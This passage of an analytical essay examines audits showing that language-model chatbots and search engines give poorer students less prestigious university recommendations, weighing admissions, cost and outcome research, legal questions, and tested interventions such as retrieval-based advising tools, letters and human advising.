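Google replied that its results are locally relevant, for colleges as for other businesses, and that its systems "don't personalize results in this way based on inferred income levels". Google's statement and the audit's findings could both be true. Suppose one town has a good state university and a poorer town has only a branch of a for-profit college. A search engine that favours nearby colleges would show worse options in the poorer town without estimating anybody's income. The audit also found that searches from dense urban areas produced better colleges than searches from rural areas, particularly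 where there were affluent zip codes nearby, which fits this explanation.

The researchers say that geography accounts for 40–80% of the trends they found. That range may refer to other measures, but if it applied to the gap in poor-outcome colleges, which is at least 20 percentage points, geography would explain 8 to 16 of those 20 points and leave 4 to 12 unexplained.

The researchers attribute the rest to click rates, personal data and advertising that colleges pay for. Clicks seem a plausible cause, because if people in a poor area often click on a heavily advertised college, it could rise in the ordinary results for everyone there. Personal data is harder to fit with the design, since a simulated search has a location but no real person's history. Geographic differences that the researchers' measures didn't capture could also explain some of the rest.

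Quillian and Phillips don't appear to have published a paper on the audit, so these explanations are hard to check. *Project 4beta Partners with Northwestern University Researchers to Explore Digital Redlining* (Birgile, 2024), a blog post from Oxylabs, which helped collect the data, gives the project's title as "Digital Redlining: Exploring Variation in the Quality of Online Search Results". A paper could show which search terms the team used, how it separated geography from income, and how much the AI summaries changed the colleges that appeared.

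The audit suggests that a chatbot could tier its recommendations without inferring anything about the student. A chatbot that searches the web may use the student's location to find nearby colleges. If the search returns weaker colleges for poorer areas, those colleges could end up on the student's list even if the model treats rich and poor users identically. Probes for class inside the model wouldn't detect this, because the difference would already be in the search results.

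## Is this filtering or advice that fits the student?

Shailya and colleagues call the class gap in their results "digital gatekeeping". They argue that the models remove top universities from poorer students' lists in advance, going by class instead of merit, even though many universities offer scholarships. The audit measured only the lists, so the charge also depends on facts about universities and students that the audit didn't collect. For the gatekeeping to harm a particular student, five things have to be true:

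1. Class alone changed the list.
2. The student could have got into a university that the model left out.
3. The student could have afforded to go there.
4. The student is worse off for missing it.
5. The list influences where the student applies.

All five may hold for some students and not for others. Suppose a chatbot leaves a top university off the lists of 1,000 poor students because of their class. If one in ten could have got in, half of those could have paid, and half of those would have applied if the chatbot had suggested it, the omission affects 25 students. The real number could be higher, because good grades help with both admission and funding. The harm would then fall mostly on a small group of poor students with excellent records.

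Some people would object to the tiering even if it harmed nobody, because they think class shouldn't affect how a student is treated. That objection only requires evidence that the tiering happens. Gatekeeping is a stronger accusation, since it implies that the student could otherwise have got into a higher-tier university.

### What counts as leaving a university out

The audit supports the claim that class changed the lists, at least for three small models and the phrase "low-class". It is harder to show that the models removed anything, since any list of three leaves out almost every university in the world. A model has removed a university because of class only if it would have suggested that university to the same student without the class label.

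By that standard, the charge of filtering fits Mistral better than Llama. Mistral seems to have moved poor students down from its usual suggestions, while Llama seems to have moved rich students up. A poor student using Llama may have lost little compared with its ordinary advice, but the gap would still be unfair if richer students got better suggestions for no good reason.

### An accurate forecast can be unfair

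The basic request gave no grades, so we can't tell which universities the imaginary student could have entered. The models also had no evidence of merit, which weakens the complaint that they went by class instead. The student asked for universities with a good chance of acceptance, and a defender of the models could argue that class affects that chance in real life, so an accurate forecast should reflect it.

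There is good evidence that family income affects the chance of admission at some American colleges. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) linked admissions records to tax records and test scores, and found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable scores. Higher admission rates explained two-thirds of that gap. In an earlier, longer version (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023), they reported that these colleges were 58% more likely to admit applicants from the top 1%, whose families earned over $611,000, than equally high-scoring applicants from families earning $91,000–114,000. If a college admitted 10% of the middle-class applicants with a given score, it would admit about 16% of those from the top 1%.

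A chatbot that gave the richer applicant better odds of admission would be right, but it would also be passing on the colleges' preferences. In the 2023 version, Chetty and colleagues attribute 46% of the rich applicants' advantage to preferences for the children of alumni and 24% to the recruitment of athletes. The rest came from stronger non-academic credentials, such as activities and leadership, for which applicants from private schools tended to get higher ratings. None of these factors predicted greater success after college, whereas test scores did, so the chatbot's odds would be a poor guide to which applicants would do well.

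Using the forecast to shorten a poor student's list would make matters worse, because a student with a 10% chance of admission to a college loses that chance by not applying. A fairer chatbot could keep the college on the list and state the odds.

Income is also a crude basis for the forecast. Only a little over 9% of applicants from the top 1% were children of alumni of the college they applied to. A forecast based on income would give the other 90% or so some credit for a family connection they don't have. The chatbot could give a better and less objectionable answer by asking whether either parent attended the college.

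The real admissions gap doesn't match the audit's class gap very well either. At equal test scores, students from the poorest 40% of families were slightly more likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college than middle-class students. An accurate forecast would favor the very rich over everyone else, but wouldn't clearly put the poor below the middle class. But all three models in the audit gave low-class students less prestigious lists than moderate-class students. At the highly selective public universities that Chetty and colleagues studied, including Texas, Berkeley and UCLA, rich and poor applicants with the same scores had virtually the same chance of admission.

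Missing grades complicate this comparison. Students from families in the top 1% made up 7.3% of those with scores comparable to Ivy-Plus students' scores, about seven times those families' share of the population. A model that uses class in place of missing grades will therefore be right more often than one that ignores class, but it will misjudge every poor student with excellent scores, and those students have the most to lose. The students in the audit were also already finishing a degree, so the chatbot could have asked for their results.

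All of this evidence concerns American undergraduates. A master's programme has little reason to recruit athletes, and an admissions office in Edinburgh or Toronto may not consider whether an applicant's parents are alumni. Nobody seems to have measured how class affects admission to master's programmes across the 40 nationalities in the audit, so the models can't have learned to predict that effect accurately from published figures.

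### Who could afford the missing university

The best evidence that poor students can afford famous universities comes from *The Missing "One-Offs"* (Hoxby and Avery, 2013). The paper covers every American student who finished high school in 2008 with a test score in the top tenth and an average grade of A– or better. Between 25,000 and 35,000 of them came from low-income families, and the vast majority of these low-income students didn't apply to any selective college.

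More than half of the low-income high achievers applied only to non-selective colleges, according to *The Hidden Supply of High-Achieving, Low Income Students* (2013), NBER's summary of the study. Only 8% applied as their richer peers usually did, to several colleges at their own level, a few more ambitious ones and a few safe ones.

Cost doesn't explain these choices, because very selective colleges offered such students so much financial aid that they would have paid less there than at the non-selective colleges they attended. The selective colleges also spent about ten times as much on teaching. In Brookings' *Good News about Low-Income Students*, Hoxby adds that low-income students who did apply were admitted, enrolled and graduated at the same rates as high-income students with the same achievement. This is compatible with the advantage Chetty and colleagues found if that advantage goes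 mainly to the very richest families, who would be a small part of a broad high-income group.

A chatbot that left out selective colleges to save these students money would make their education more expensive. It would also repeat a mistake that many of them already make when choosing where to apply.

The pattern may have changed since 2008. Chetty and colleagues found that the poorest students applied to Ivy-Plus colleges 19% more often than middle-class students with comparable scores. They think their results differ from Hoxby's earlier work partly because they measured each family's income instead of estimating it from where the family lived. Their data were also more recent, from after colleges had expanded their recruitment of low-income students. This affects how many students miss out on these colleges, but not how much aid they would be offered there.

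A more important limit is that Hoxby and Avery studied American teenagers applying for first degrees in their own country. Shailya and colleagues asked about master's degrees, and American universities are foreign for 39 of their 40 nationalities. Their paper mentions "numerous" scholarships but gives no data on them, and lists scholarships among the things its imaginary student profiles can't capture.

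Foreign students typically pay more than national students in about two-thirds of OECD countries, according to OECD's *How is tertiary education financed*. OECD's *Education at a Glance 2024* describes some countries that charge no tuition and support students generously, some that combine high fees with high support, and others that charge low or moderate fees and support a smaller share of students. Foreign students may not qualify for support designed for national students.

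Some scholarships for study abroad have very few places compared with the number of students who might want them. Education Progress' *New funding sources of scholarships are emerging* gives the example of Schwarzman Scholars, which funds a one-year master's at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It takes up to 200 students a year, of whom 20% are Chinese and 40% American, leaving at most 80 places for students from other countries. Some South Asian foundations combine scholarships with loans, so recipients may have to repay part of the money.

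It is far from certain that a poor student from Nigeria or Peru could afford a famous foreign university. Some could go with full funding, but for many others, leaving it out of the recommendations would be realistic. The claim that students could have paid is well supported for high-achieving American undergraduates but mostly untested for the students in the audit.

The audit doesn't show that the models were fitting their advice to a budget. It didn't record prices, so it can't establish whether the poorer students' lists were cheaper overall. Most of the suggestions were in the United States and Britain, neither of which is known for low fees. Boston University, the university Gemma suggested most often to low-class students, is private and expensive, so replacing Oxford with it makes the list less prestigious without obviously saving the student any money. An auditor could compare the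 lists' costs by looking up the fees and typical funding for each suggestion.

### What the student loses

Shailya and colleagues say that prestige is a key factor in later outcomes, and cite Dale and Krueger's *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (2002). The citation is surprising because that paper is best known for finding that selectivity made little difference to most students' earnings.

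Selective colleges admit students who would probably earn more wherever they studied, so Dale and Krueger compared students who had applied to, and got into, similar colleges but chose different ones. Those who went to more selective colleges earned about the same as those who didn't. But students from low-income families earned more if they went to a selective college. The citation therefore supports the gatekeeping charge, but only for poorer students.

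A follow-up study, *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career* (Dale and Krueger, 2011), used government earnings records for people who entered college in 1976 and 1989. With ordinary controls, such as grades and test scores, attending a more selective college seemed to raise earnings considerably. When the study also controlled for the selectivity of the colleges each student had applied to, which partly reflects ambition and ability, the effect was generally indistinguishable from zero. It stayed large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education.

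To study effects that an average can hide, Chetty and colleagues compared applicants whom an Ivy-Plus college admitted from its waiting list with those it rejected from the same list. The choice between them often depends on something unrelated to their prospects, such as whether the college orchestra needs a particular instrument. To check this, the team looked at how the same applicants did at other Ivy-Plus colleges. Those whom one college admitted from its waiting list were no more likely to get into the others than those it rejected, which suggests that they weren't stronger candidates.

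According to the 2026 version, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average public flagship raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller. In the earlier version, admission from the waiting list had no statistically significant effect on students' average earnings rank or their chance of reaching the top quarter of earners.

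This comparison is close to one in the audit, where Mistral's top recommendations were Stanford, an Ivy-Plus college, for high-income students and Texas, a public flagship, for low-income ones. If 8 in 100 students would reach the top 1% of earners after attending the flagship, about 12 of the same 100 would do so after attending the Ivy-Plus college. Four students would gain a great deal, while most of the others would earn about the same either way.

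How much a student loses by missing a university depends as much on where they go instead as on the university they miss. Chetty and colleagues found that the benefit of attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of a flagship did not differ significantly by parental income. But poorer students tended to have weaker colleges to fall back on, so they gained more from admission. This may help explain why Dale and Krueger found larger benefits for disadvantaged students. It also means that a poor student may lose much less if a chatbot steers them to a flagship such as Texas than if it steers them to a weak local college.

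Research on undermatching suggests the same conclusion, but its methods are weaker. University at Buffalo's *'Undermatched' students less likely to graduate on time compared to peers* (2018) reports a study in which undermatched students were less likely to graduate within four or six years than peers at colleges that suited their qualifications. The study controlled for some differences between the students, but its result is still a correlation. Someone who chooses a less selective college to keep a job or care for a relative might have taken longer to graduate anywhere.

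Critics think researchers have overstated the importance of undermatching. In *Conceptual and Methodological Problems in Research on College Undermatch*, Bastedo and Flaster (2014) question whether researchers know which differences between colleges affect students' outcomes. They also doubt that anyone can accurately predict who would get into colleges that judge applicants holistically, or that matching students to colleges by test scores would reduce inequality. The Harvard Crimson's *Is Undermatching Overvalued?* explains their first point by noting that disadvantaged students often choose between a community college and a four-year college, a choice that research on undermatching tends to overlook.

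If Bastedo and Flaster are right, a fall in QS rank is a poor measure of harm. A drop from 44th place to 116th might make little difference to a student, while a drop from a solid regional university to a college where few students graduate could matter enormously. The audit's averages can't distinguish these cases.

There is less evidence about master's degrees. *The payoff to school selectivity*, published in 2012, applied methods similar to Dale and Krueger's to MBA programmes and found substantial returns to selectivity. Prestige may therefore matter more at this level, at least in business, where classmates and recruiters are part of what students pay for. The same may not apply to a master's in social policy or chemistry.

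### Whether a list changes where students apply

No published study appears to have tracked where students apply after a chatbot recommends universities to them. The closest evidence is about Naviance, an online tool that American high schools use to help students choose colleges. Its creators say that more than 40% of the country's high-school students have access to it.

For each college, Naviance shows a chart of recent applicants from the student's school. Each dot gives one applicant's grades and test score, and its colour shows whether they got in. Dashed lines mark the average grades and score of those admitted. To protect privacy, the chart appears only if enough students from the school have applied to that college.

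Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching*, studied about 70,000 applicants from 220 public high schools. They compared students who applied before their school adopted Naviance with those who applied afterwards, and used test scores to judge whether a student had undermatched.

Among the strongest quarter of applicants, undermatching rose from 15% to 24% after schools adopted the tool. The increase remained after the team accounted for grades, test scores, race, gender, whether students' parents had been to college, and whether students had used a fee waiver. These students also applied to somewhat weaker colleges. The best-funded college on a typical student's list spent about $7,000 less per student than before, and the highest graduation rate on the list was about two percentage points lower.

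The likely reason is that students treated the average as a minimum. About half of a college's admitted students are below its average, but a student whose dot would fall below the dashed lines might conclude there was no point in applying. The effect was largest for students near the bottom of the high-achieving group, who were still good candidates for many of the most competitive colleges. In Florida, strong students shifted from famous national colleges to less competitive ones in their own state.

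The data on the charts were accurate, so a tool can discourage a student without misstating their chances. The privacy rule may also have contributed, because a selective college that few people from the school had applied to would have no chart. A chatbot's list could have a similar effect by leaving out such a college.

Still, evidence from Naviance only partly applies to chatbots. Naviance shows the same charts to rich and poor students at a school, and the main results don't separate the two groups. Students may also trust a chart of past admissions results more than three names from a chatbot, although a chatbot can explain its suggestions persuasively. Tomkins and colleagues had no data on where students enrolled, and the schools they studied weren't a representative sample.

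Naviance also helped some students. An earlier study by Mulhern, which Tomkins and colleagues cite, found that it led more students, especially those from lower-income families, to attend four-year colleges. After schools adopted the tool, students also applied to one more college on average. A chatbot could likewise help a student who hadn't considered university, while discouraging another who should have aimed higher.

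Students say that a bad report from an AI tool would rarely make them drop a university, but the Naviance students might well have said the same about a chart.

### Three students with little money

Whether leaving out a university is filtering or tailoring depends on what the student wants as well as what they can afford. One test is whether the student would still want the university on the list if they knew its net price and their chance of getting in. Three imaginary students show how this works.

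Amina asks for the cheapest good chemistry courses and says that her family can pay $6,000 a year. Leaving out a university that would cost her $30,000 is tailoring, because it applies the limit she set. But if a famous university with a high sticker price would charge her $4,000 after grants, leaving it out would be filtering, even if the chatbot was trying to follow her instructions, because nothing in her request justifies assuming that she can't afford prestigious universities.

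Suppose a student named Ben asks which universities are strongest in chemistry. To explain a dip in his grades, he mentions that he has worked evenings since his father lost his job. He hasn't asked for cheaper universities and may not expect them. If the chatbot replaces some universities because of that remark without telling him, he can't object. It could instead give him the list he asked for, add what each university would cost someone in his position, and ask whether he has a budget.

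The five claims behind the gatekeeping charge are most likely to all be true for a student like Chloe, who has the best grades in her year and no money. If she is an American applying for a first degree, Hoxby and Avery's results suggest that the most selective colleges may be among her cheapest options, and a list without them would be a serious failure. If she is applying for a master's abroad, her list should probably include some ambitious programmes with full funding and one she could afford without a scholarship. A list of three famous universities that didn't mention money would also be poor advice.

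The student in the audit falls between Amina and Ben, because the request mentions a financial background but doesn't ask for low prices. Fair-minded people could read that request differently, which is one reason the audit can't settle whether the models were filtering.

A chatbot that ignored class and gave everyone the same list would fail Amina, who told it what she could pay. It could also harm students more widely, because many struggle with the cost even after grants. The Century Foundation's *The Real Price of College* reports that about three in four Americans at public universities pay or borrow at least 20% of their family's annual income for each year of study. Low-income students at community colleges, the cheapest option, can face net prices of more than $8,000 a year. Aid tends to be most generous in the first year, so the price often rises after that, and a student who can't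 pay for the later years may end up with debt and no qualification.

This is a good argument against requiring identical lists, but a weak defence of tiering. A budget limits what a student can pay, so it should affect the prestige of the recommendations only where prestige costs more. A chatbot that respects a budget should look for the best universities within it. If a better university has the same net price as the one the chatbot was going to suggest, the student's poverty is no reason to suggest the lesser one.

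An audit could help tell filtering from tailored advice by comparing the universities suggested to rich and poor students at similar net prices. If poor students were sent to less prestigious universities only because those were cheaper, that would look like tailoring. If those universities cost the same as the ones suggested to rich students, or more, the suggestions would be hard to defend as budget advice.

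### Does the law on discrimination reach advice?

UNESCO's *Convention against discrimination in education* (1960) is an international treaty that covers discrimination by income. It lists "economic condition" alongside race, sex, religion and other grounds. A UNESCO commentary (2005) describes the treaty as binding in international law and reports that 91 states had ratified it by 2005.

Parts of the definition seem to fit the gatekeeping charge. Article 1 covers any "distinction, exclusion, limitation or preference" on one of the listed grounds that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing equality of treatment in education, so a chatbot's developer wouldn't need to have intended the result. One example it gives is limiting a person or group to education of an inferior standard, and its definition of education includes access to education.

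But the Convention doesn't mention advice, guidance or recommendations. A student who gets a worse list can still apply anywhere, so a lawyer would have to argue that poor advice impairs equal treatment or access even when no university has turned the student away. The Naviance study would help, because its results suggest that information alone can change where people apply. The argument would still be difficult to make without evidence that chatbots have a similar effect.

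The Convention's duties also fall on states, not on private companies. Article 3 requires states to end administrative practices that discriminate in education and to make sure, by law if necessary, that pupils are admitted without discrimination. This wording would more easily cover a chatbot that a state school or education ministry provided to students than it would cover ChatGPT. To challenge a private chatbot, a student would probably need a national law that went further than the treaty.

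The treaty lets public authorities treat their nationals differently over fees, scholarships or help to study abroad only "on the basis of merit or need". A government can therefore give a student more help because they are poor. This exception would be an odd basis for defending a chatbot that suggested a less prestigious university at the same price because the student was poor.

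## What changes the recommendations

Students can change what they tell a chatbot, and developers can change how it builds its list. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but they have rarely checked whether the changes make poor and rich students' lists more similar. The evidence is better on what happens after a student receives good advice, because large trials have tested letters, tuition guarantees and human advisers.

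### Rewording the request

Shailya and colleagues added a request for "universities that are regionally accessible from my location" to their basic prompt. All three models then suggested much less prestigious universities, but the accessibility scores, which measure closeness to home, barely improved.

| Model | Reputation, basic request | Reputation, regional request | Accessibility, basic request | Accessibility, regional request |
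|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Llama | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A university in the student's own country scores 1 for accessibility, so Gemma's average of 0.15 means that at most 15% of its suggestions were scored as home universities. The maximum is 17% for Mistral and 40% for Llama. On these figures, students who asked for something regional mostly got foreign universities that ranked lower and weren't much nearer.

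Failed name matches may explain part of this. The team also scored how well each model covered each country's universities. A zero means that the model named none of them or only those at the bottom of the national ranking. India scored zero in all three models, with or without the extra sentence. It would be odd if Indian students who asked for regional universities never got a well-ranked Indian one. It is just as odd that Llama's scores for Japan, Germany and Italy fell from above 0.8 to zero. If the software missed local universities, the extra sentence may have worked better than the table suggests.

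The paper gives no reputation scores by class for this request. A figure caption reports that the lists still followed income, but not whether the gap grew or shrank. The extra sentence is also about distance, not price.

It is also unknown how the team's other addition, an excellent academic record, affected poor students' lists. Stating grades still seems sensible because doing so reduced the effect of class on the ratings in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*.

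### Leaving class out

A student could avoid mentioning their income class. This might help with Mistral, which seemed to move poor students down from its usual suggestions, but less with Llama, which seemed to move rich students up. Other clues in the conversation might reveal the student's class anyway.

Silence has a cost, because a chatbot can't estimate a student's net price without knowing the family's income. Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Gap*, list the average yearly net price for local students at four Michigan colleges, using federal data from 2019:

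| College | All students | Family income up to $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | $14,860 | $3,249 |
| Michigan State University | $18,576 | $7,058 |
| Eastern Michigan University | $14,406 | $12,316 |
| Washtenaw Community College | $5,286 | $3,912 |

For a student from the poorest income group, the University of Michigan costs about $9,000 a year less than Eastern Michigan, and even less than the community college. It also graduates 91% of its students, compared with 41% at Eastern Michigan. Without the student's income, a chatbot would rate Eastern Michigan as slightly cheaper, so a student who doesn't mention a low income could miss the best reason to apply to the University of Michigan.

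As a compromise, the student can first ask for a list based on grades and subject, then give the family's income and ask what each university would cost. The income can't change which universities are already on the list, but it might change which of them the chatbot then recommends.

### A request that separates grades from money

A single message can do much the same if it keeps ability and money apart. Suppose a student in Michigan has good grades and little money:

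> I'm in my last year of high school in Michigan and want to study mechanical engineering. I have a grade average of 3.8 out of 4 and an SAT score of 1250. Choose eight universities by how well they fit my record and subject, before you consider price. Include three ambitious ones, three where I'd be a typical student and two that are very likely to admit me. My family earns about $28,000 a year and can pay $5,000 a year towards all my costs. I'm willing to apply for grants and scholarships. For each university, look up the published price and the net price for a family with my income, and give the source and year. If one costs more than $5,000 after aid, keep it on the list and tell me what other funding could close the gap. If you can't find a price, say so.

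The grades are evidence of ability, so the model has less reason to infer ability from class. The income can be used in a net price calculation and doesn't have the insulting connotations of "low-class". The budget limits what the family pays rather than the published price. On the 2019 figures, both the University of Michigan and the community college fit within $5,000. None of the four colleges would fit if the chatbot used the averages for all students.

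Nobody has tested whether a request like this narrows the class gap, and the prices the chatbot gives will still be estimates. American students usually learn their net price only after a college admits them, and they have to reapply for aid every year (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, *The Power of Certainty*, 2022). A good answer would therefore cover the forms and deadlines as well as the price. Someone applying for a master's abroad would need to change the second paragraph, perhaps to ask which scholarships accept applicants of their nationality and how many places each one offers.

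### Tools that ask and look things up

Few students will write such a careful message, so a well-designed tool would ask for the missing facts. *AdvisorX* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that does this for people already at university. It keeps a profile of each student and works out what else it needs to answer a question. It then searches university documents, a course database or the web, or asks the student. A human adviser reviews every draft answer.

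Of the eight advisers who tried the system, five rated it useful and three were neutral. They found hedged answers misleading, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that such a tool should decline to answer when its sources are insufficient. A tool for university advice would then report that its sources give no price for a student's income group instead of estimating one.

There have been larger tests of *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Nguyen-Duc, Vu Manh and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent RAG for Real-World University Admissions Counseling*, built such a system for a university in Hanoi. It searches the university's documents by keyword and meaning, then a language model scores the results and keeps the best two passages. If an answer doesn't cite a passage, the system discards it and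 generates a new one.

On 100 test questions, the rate of invented information fell from 15% without retrieval to 1.45% with it. The 1.45% can't be a simple share of 100 answers, so the team may have averaged several runs or counted something smaller than a whole answer. The results from real use are more informative. Over two weeks, the team checked 6,079 answers by hand and judged 92% of them correct. Many of the errors came in long conversations or in response to personal or vague questions, all of which are common when someone is choosing a university.

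Retrieval also depends on current documents. Reporters who tested community college chatbots for The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) found that one named a college president who had left the year before and another gave the wrong hours for the financial aid office. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws on official admissions websites to suggest answers for application forms and leaves the student to decide what to submit.

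Better facts won't necessarily remove tiering. If a model picks three universities and then looks up their prices, class can still affect which three it picks. A safer design would find universities by grades and subject, calculate each one's net price, and only then apply the budget. Universities above the budget could appear in a separate group, each with the scholarships that might make it affordable. This design is still a proposal, and none of the teams above tested whether its tool's recommendations vary by income class.

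*Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (Kartholy, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias rate of 0% for a chatbot that recommends engineering subjects, not universities. The team told the chatbot to avoid words such as "typically" and "usually", then searched its answers for stereotypes phrased with those words. This is a weak test, because a chatbot could steer every poor student towards a weaker option without using any of those words.

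The students mentioned their identity in only eight of the 75 test prompts. Even with a perfect method for detecting bias, finding none in eight answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The team also scored its own chatbot's accuracy, which averaged 9.76 out of 10 at the final settings. Kartholy and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the risk of missing subtle bias. The Hanoi study is much stronger evidence of accuracy, but detecting tiering would require a paired-prompt audit.

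### Showing students what the model assumes

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows, beside the conversation, the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. Users can correct an estimate and have the chatbot answer again.

In a test, 19 people asked for advice on an outfit, a holiday and an exercise plan. After six messages, the estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. The team didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so the accuracy of that estimate is unknown.

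Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days after he set his status to "low". Another noticed that answers became much shorter when she changed the education or status setting. A student could use the same settings to check whether a chatbot's list of universities depends on class.

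Participants rated their desire to use the control buttons at 6 out of 7 on average. But five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor user might not enjoy marking their own status as "low". Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates, so the study shows little about how a school leaver from a poor family would react.

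Correcting the estimate may not help a student whose status the model has guessed correctly. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the better settings didn't match who she was. A poor student might have to pose as rich to get a more ambitious list of universities, and would then lose the advice on funding. Separate controls for how ambitious the list is and for the family's budget would let the student get both.

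### Would a better list change where students apply?

Hoxby and Turner's *What High-Achieving Low-Income Students Know About College* describes an early randomised trial that sent poor students with high test scores letters with individual information about applications and net prices. The letters substantially raised their chances of applying to selective colleges, getting in and enrolling. The Hechinger Report puts the increase in applications at 48%, and adds that the students were 40% more likely to apply to colleges that matched their qualifications.

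A much larger trial found no such effect. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) studied 785,000 low- and middle-income students with above-average test scores. The College Board, which runs the SAT, sent most of them brochures or emails with a personal list of 12 colleges. Six were ambitious, four suited the student's scores and two were safe. The materials also helped students compare likely costs and graduation rates.

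This is close to the list that a good chatbot would produce, but it didn't change where students enrolled. The estimated effect on enrolment at four-year colleges was 0.0 percentage points, and the results rule out an increase of more than 0.4 points. In the year when the team could check, students were no more likely to attend any of the 12 colleges on their list, or any of the six ambitious ones. The strongest students didn't respond either.

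Many students may have ignored the material, since only about a third of those with a list on the College Board's website opened it. But Gurantz and colleagues calculate that even after allowing for this, the effect would generally be below one percentage point. Students did send their scores to more colleges when the College Board let them do so for free. They added both more and less selective colleges, but their enrolment stayed the same.

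The two trials differed in design as well as size. Hoxby told Chalkbeat (2019) that the College Board's version was nothing close to what she and Turner would have designed. Gurantz suggested to Higher Ed Dive that such a large group might need more personalised material. A chatbot can personalise far more than a brochure, and the student has already chosen to ask it. If lists have little influence, tiered lists would also do limited harm, although the Naviance charts did change where strong students applied.

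### A promise of free tuition

In a trial of its HAIL scholarship, the University of Michigan got a much larger response by writing to poor students with good grades and guaranteeing them four years of free tuition if it admitted them, with no financial aid forms to complete. Most would have qualified for free tuition anyway. Dynarski and colleagues found that 68% of the students with the guarantee applied and 27% enrolled, compared with 26% and 12% of a control group.

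A later trial separated the promise from the information. The university sent some students the guarantee and others a similar letter about its existing free tuition programme, which requires aid forms and confirms eligibility only after admission. A control group got the usual publicity. Burland and colleagues report these results for 1,796 students:

| Letter | Applied | Effect on enrolment |
|---|---|---|
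| Guarantee of free tuition | 63% | Rose from 17% to 26% |
| Information about free tuition | 44% | None detected |
| Usual publicity | 35% | – |

A chatbot can tell students about aid, but it can't guarantee them free tuition. On this evidence, accurate advice about aid might persuade some more students to apply without changing how many enrol. The guarantee also raised enrolment by less than it did in the first trial, by nine percentage points instead of 15. In The Hechinger Report's *Study finds guaranteed free tuition lures low-income students*, Dynarski says this is because poor families had become more aware of financial aid.

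*Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports new results from the first trial. The guarantee made students 12 percentage points more likely to earn a degree from a highly selective college. It raised the share who graduated within four years by four points, but after six years the share with a degree was 63% in both groups. Corrected records also overturned an earlier finding that the guarantee led more students to go to college at all, and showed that it mostly moved students who would have gone to a different college.

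### What human advisers achieve

Intensive advising has increased the number of students who graduate. *Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students* (Barr and Castleman, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Bottom Line, an American advising programme. Its advisers meet students every three or four weeks in the last year of school, for 10 to 15 hours in total. They help students choose colleges, apply, deal with financial aid and make the final decision.

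In the trial of 2,422 students, the offer of advising raised the share who earned a bachelor's degree within five years by 7.6 percentage points, and within six years by 9.6, according to the American Economic Association's *Navigating the college choice process* (2025). Barr and Castleman estimate that about 70% of the improvement came from students enrolling at better colleges. Students whose first preferences suited them least gained the most.

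These students benefited greatly from better choices, but the choices came with months of practical help, which cost about $2,000 per student before college. Some students also had advisers on campus after they enrolled, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a better list.

Remote advising has had weaker results. *Virtual Advising Alone Insufficient to Make a Difference in College Admission* (Campus Technology, 2019) describes a trial in which poor students who got virtual advising felt more supported and applied to more four-year colleges, but were no more likely to get in or enrol. *Virtual Advising for High-Achieving High School Students* (Gurantz, Pender and colleagues, 2020) found that remote advising did not affect whether students went to college, though most of these high-achieving students would probably have gone anyway.

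A chatbot could stay in contact with a student all year, remind them of deadlines and help with aid forms for far less than $2,000. No published trial appears to have tested whether this would change where poor students enrol. Barr attributes much of Bottom Line's success to the relationships that advisers build with students, which may be the hardest part for a chatbot to reproduce.
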